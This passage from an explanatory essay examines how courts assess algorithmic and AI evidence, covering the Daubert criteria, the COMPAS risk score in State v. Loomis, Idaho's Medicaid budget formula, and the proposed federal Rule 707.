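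The figures show that people seldom appeal, even when they know they have been refused something important. A patient whose insurer won't pay for treatment knows about the refusal and usually has a doctor who thinks the treatment is necessary. A refused loan applicant has no such professional on her side, so she may be even less likely to challenge the decision. This is only an inference, because loans and medical care differ in many other ways.

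### What judges know about scientific evidence

A complaint that reaches court often depends on technical evidence. In the leading US case on such evidence, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable science away from juries, an approach many states later adopted. The court suggested that judges ask whether the theory could be tested and proved false, what the method's error rate was, whether other scientists had reviewed the work, and whether the field generally accepted it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability, and he suspected that some federal judges would not know either.

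Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Asking the Gatekeepers* by telephoning 400 state trial judges from across the country. They asked the judges how useful each of the court's criteria was and how they would apply it, then assessed whether the answers showed that the judges understood it.

Most judges supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability and 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "This model predicts default better than chance" is falsifiable because a researcher could compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did. An error rate is how often a method gives the wrong answer. A judge needs to ask which kind of wrong answer the rate counts, because a fraud detector that misses few thieves may still flag many honest people.

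These results are worrying, but they don't mean that 95 per cent of judges get technical cases wrong. The researchers asked judges to explain abstract ideas over the telephone, without written arguments or experts to help them, and didn't check whether their rulings were correct. A judge who can't define an error rate might still see the problem when a lawyer points out that a test wrongly accuses one person in ten. The researchers also didn't count a vague but partly correct answer as understanding. The survey is now 25 years old, and younger judges may have had better training.

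It suggests that judges depend heavily on what the two sides tell them. A judge who doesn't know to ask about false accusations will hear about them only if one side's expert raises the point, and that expert will need data.

### A secret risk score and a benefits formula

Two American cases show how much difference this makes. In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether someone will commit further crimes. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

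Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, pointing out that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score. Doing so could reveal wrong inputs, but not how much weight COMPAS gave each answer or whether that weight was justified.

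The court did bar judges from relying on such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also contain warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rated minority offenders too high.

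A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction for this defendant. He might ignore the score, discount it slightly or believe it anyway. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

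One point in the ruling's favour is that the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. An accurate score might also be fairer than a judge's unaided guess about who will reoffend, which is just as hard to inspect. But somebody would have to test the score to know whether it was accurate, which doesn't always require the formula. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in a Florida county. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe disputed the analysis, but the two sides could at least argue about results.

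*K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal case in Idaho, concerned the state's Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's health care and for help that lets adults with developmental disabilities live in the community. Around 2011, the state started using a new formula to set each person's budget for this help, and many budgets fell sharply. When people asked why, officials said the formula was a trade secret.

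The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on behalf of those affected. The judge ordered the state to disclose the formula, which allowed the claimants' experts to examine it and the data behind it. They found that the state had discarded most of the past records because they were so full of errors and gaps. The records it kept were too few and unrepresentative to predict people's needs reliably. In 2016, Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated the claimants' constitutional right to fair procedures. Under a later settlement, the state agreed to develop a new one.

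The Idaho judge had experts who had seen the formula and could show him a fault that was easy to understand once someone had found it. There is no reason to think he knew more statistics than the Wisconsin judges. The claimants also had advantages that Loomis lacked. They sued as a group, so experts cost little compared with the total amount at stake, and the formula belonged to the state rather than an outside company.

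### The proposed rule on AI evidence

American federal courts already test expert testimony for reliability. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the testimony to help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. The rule covers an expert who uses an AI tool, but it may not cover a police officer who runs a facial recognition program and reports the match without knowing how the program works.

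Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gives a starker example in an abstract included in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*. No rule squarely prevents an officer or a victim from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. Bellin looks for a solution in the rule against hearsay, which restricts evidence of what somebody said outside court. The judges and lawyers who advise on the federal evidence rules doubt this will work. The usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, which is not possible with a program.

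Their own solution was a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The party relying on the machine would have to show that it was reliable, which is roughly the reverse of England's presumption that a computer was working properly. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), the committee published a draft in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

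Comments on the draft were divided. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already introducing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the draft, predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The department thought existing rules were enough. Many others said the term "machine-generated" covered too much.

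In May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed for now, and rewrote the draft. The new version, in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of everything a machine generates. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as an unbiased validation test. In June, the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

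The narrower wording has not settled what counts as AI. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting in October struggled to say how AI-generated conclusions differ from the results of ordinary software. The distinction could matter a great deal, because the redraft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition might exclude an accounting program like Horizon, which just adds up transactions.

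The rule may never come into force. Even in May, it was more than three years away at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). By November, officials were moving towards shelving the whole AI project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). The rule would not have helped Loomis anyway, because the federal rules of evidence don't bind state courts and mostly don't apply to sentencing.

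### Specialist courts and neutral experts

Governments can also give technical cases to judges who understand them. Germany's Federal Patent Court has judges with scientific or engineering training who sit alongside legally trained judges. Judges on a similar court for automated decisions could apply what they learned about error rates or biased samples in one case to the next, and lawyers would find it harder to mislead them. Fraser, who heard the Horizon litigation, had long experience of technology disputes, which probably helped him see the flaws in the Post Office's statistics.

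But a specialist court would hear repeatedly from the same lenders and software companies, while most applicants would appear only once. Its judges might gradually adopt the industry's assumptions about what is normal. Many disputes also depend on ordinary law, as Robodebt did, and a degree in computer science would not help a judge decide them.

Judges can also appoint a neutral expert for a single case, as the Vienna court did in the Austrian credit case. American federal judges have this power under Rule 706 but seldom use it. A neutral expert is most useful when only one side can afford its own. Such an expert could have told the Wisconsin judges how COMPAS worked and what validating it would require, perhaps under an order to keep Northpointe's method secret.

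The main objection is that a judge who can't assess the evidence can't assess the neutral expert either, and may simply adopt the expert's conclusions. The expert's official position also makes any mistakes harder to challenge than those of a witness known to be paid by one side. The parties should therefore be able to see the expert's data, question the expert and call experts of their own. Unless the court or the state pays for this, the parties have to, and in a dispute over a refused loan the neutral expert's fee alone could exceed the sum at stake.
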